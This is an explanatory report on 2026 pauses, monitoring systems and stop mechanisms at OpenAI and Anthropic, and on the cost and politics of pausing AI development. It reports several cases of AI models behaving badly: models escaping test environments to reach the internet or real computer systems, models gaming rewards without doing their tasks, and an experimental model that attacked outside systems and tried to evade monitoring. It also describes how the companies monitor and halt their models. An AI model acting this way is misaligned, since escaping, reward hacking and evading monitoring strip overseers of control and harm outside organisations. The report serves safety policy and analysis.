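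OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models above a certain level. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule is valuable because uncertain staff don't have to argue for a stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its main safety policy.

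On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, and OpenAI paused again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, says that, according to OpenAI, a monitor detected the incident. The summer's investment in monitoring therefore seems to have helped, although better isolation would have prevented it.

This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models, and lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI used teams of AI agents during the pause to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown faults in open-source software and in the company's own services, which engineers repaired before training resumed (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement).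 OpenAI also disconnected the training of its most advanced models from the internet.

Outsiders have only partly checked these repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

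By November, OpenAI had turned its improvised stops into a standing system called Control Room. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before each answer. When a person or an automatic monitor stops a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly to avoid requesting them every time. The Insider adds that any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved written argument that it is safe.

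Deciding to stop a task can now take far longer than stopping it. If the alert and the staff's decision each take the full 30 minutes, the 35-second stop makes up about 1% of the total time. Letting the monitor stop a task by itself removes most of the delay, but a false alarm can then interrupt expensive research before anyone can overrule it.

If Control Room breaks down, every request to the models it covers is refused until it is working again. This makes sense for research on potentially dangerous agents, where losing a few hours does less harm than an uncontrolled model could. In a customer-facing service, the same rule could cause a worldwide outage like Cloudflare's in 2025.

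OpenAI has also started to require more preparation before training begins. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare, but acknowledges that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous.

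### Anthropic's halts and reassigned engineers

Anthropic had begun to invest in fallbacks before its own incidents in July 2026. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They returned to a saved copy from three days earlier and changed the training tasks before continuing. Developers save such copies routinely, so this rollback required few extra resources. It worked because staff noticed the bad behaviour before weeks of training had built on it.

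In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for about a month because it was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after they were repaired. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use.

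Also starting in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic disclosed the move only on 31 August, but it began before the July incidents and was not a response to them. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

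Despite this large investment, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company's test environment was mistakenly left open to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic concluded that its spring programme had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by other organisations.

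Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own evaluations too. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Engineers then built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluations resumed, but at the end of August some training environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is properly closed, and to monitor the model continuously.

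Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating to study what poor training environments can do. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring. None of the other models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports the decision to stop and repair the environments in April, but it doesn't show how many incidents the freeze prevented, since normal training uses a far smaller share of faulty tasks. In its later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

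On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no incident had caused the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic wants to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended, and will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work, more than 100 other employees are moving, and smaller research projects continue.

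### What the developers have published about costs

OpenAI and Anthropic have published only partial information, and neither company's accounts of these cases compare the cost of a prepared fallback with the cost of an improvised response.

| Response | Length | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | About 24 hours | None |
| OpenAI's pause of the long-running model | Not published | None |
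| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training | "Great cost and delays", with no amount |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A competitive cost, with no amount |
| Anthropic's reassignment of engineers | Early April to early summer for most teams | About 150 product engineers |
| Anthropic's pause of training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | None |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over competitors |

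A rough estimate is possible for the engineers. If each of the 150 spent ten weeks on the new work, at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for a hazard analysis, their pay came to

150 × 10 × $5,000 = $7.5m

The larger cost was probably the products they would otherwise have built, and Anthropic has given no figure for those.

OpenAI has published one useful number, which is that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing capacity as the model activity it watches. Suppose a pause idles that capacity completely and the monitoring runs all year. To pay for itself through shorter or fewer pauses alone, the monitoring would have to save

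0.20 × 365 = 73 days

of stoppage a year. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days together, and the first stopped only some of its work. On computing costs alone, occasional pauses would therefore be cheaper than constant monitoring. The calculation leaves out the value of reaching the market earlier and, more importantly, the harm that an unmonitored agent can do to other organisations. Hugging Face bore some of the cost of OpenAI's missing safeguards, as the city of San Francisco did when Waymo's vehicles blocked its junctions.

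Share prices don't reliably show what a pause costs either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. But the company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### Whether a developer should pause alone

The strongest objection to pausing AI development is that competitors will carry on. Fudan University, in a summary of a report on pausing, describes the argument that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, under conditions others can verify.

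Anthropic changed its own rules in line with this reasoning. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies partly on public goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and government policy, which Anthropic sets in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Nine months after the change, Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway, but it did so by choice, so outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

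Amodei still considers a general stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers should slow down enough to build it safely rather than stop. He wants laws that require testing, outside evaluators working within each company, and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with such evaluators.

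Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own on the same day. They said that OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, as the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Common standards would reduce the disadvantage for careful companies, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce them. Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that an agreement with rivals may be hard to reach.

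Others think the companies are asking for too little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said companies should use the time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, goes further and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He thinks making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so slowing down only in the United States can't be enough.

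Amodei also hopes competitors will copy a company that sets a good example. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy encourages competitors to race towards powerful AI as well as towards better safety. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

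More basically, outsiders may be unable to confirm that a pause is real. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can confirm when it starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. After OpenAI's August pause, some readers quoted by Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, suggested that a laboratory could use safety as an excuse for a disappointing training run. Evaluators with access to internal records could check both the dates and the repairs.

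The competitive harm from a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by three months and a pause delays all its work. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of the lead, and a six-week pause nearly half. A pause of several years would use up any company's current lead, so Lifland's plan, unlike a response to a single incident, depends on an international agreement.

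Preparation can make it easier to stop even without an agreement, because a developer that has already tested its isolation measures, kept a usable earlier model and installed a stop system has less to build while training is paused. A developer can make these preparations whatever its competitors decide.
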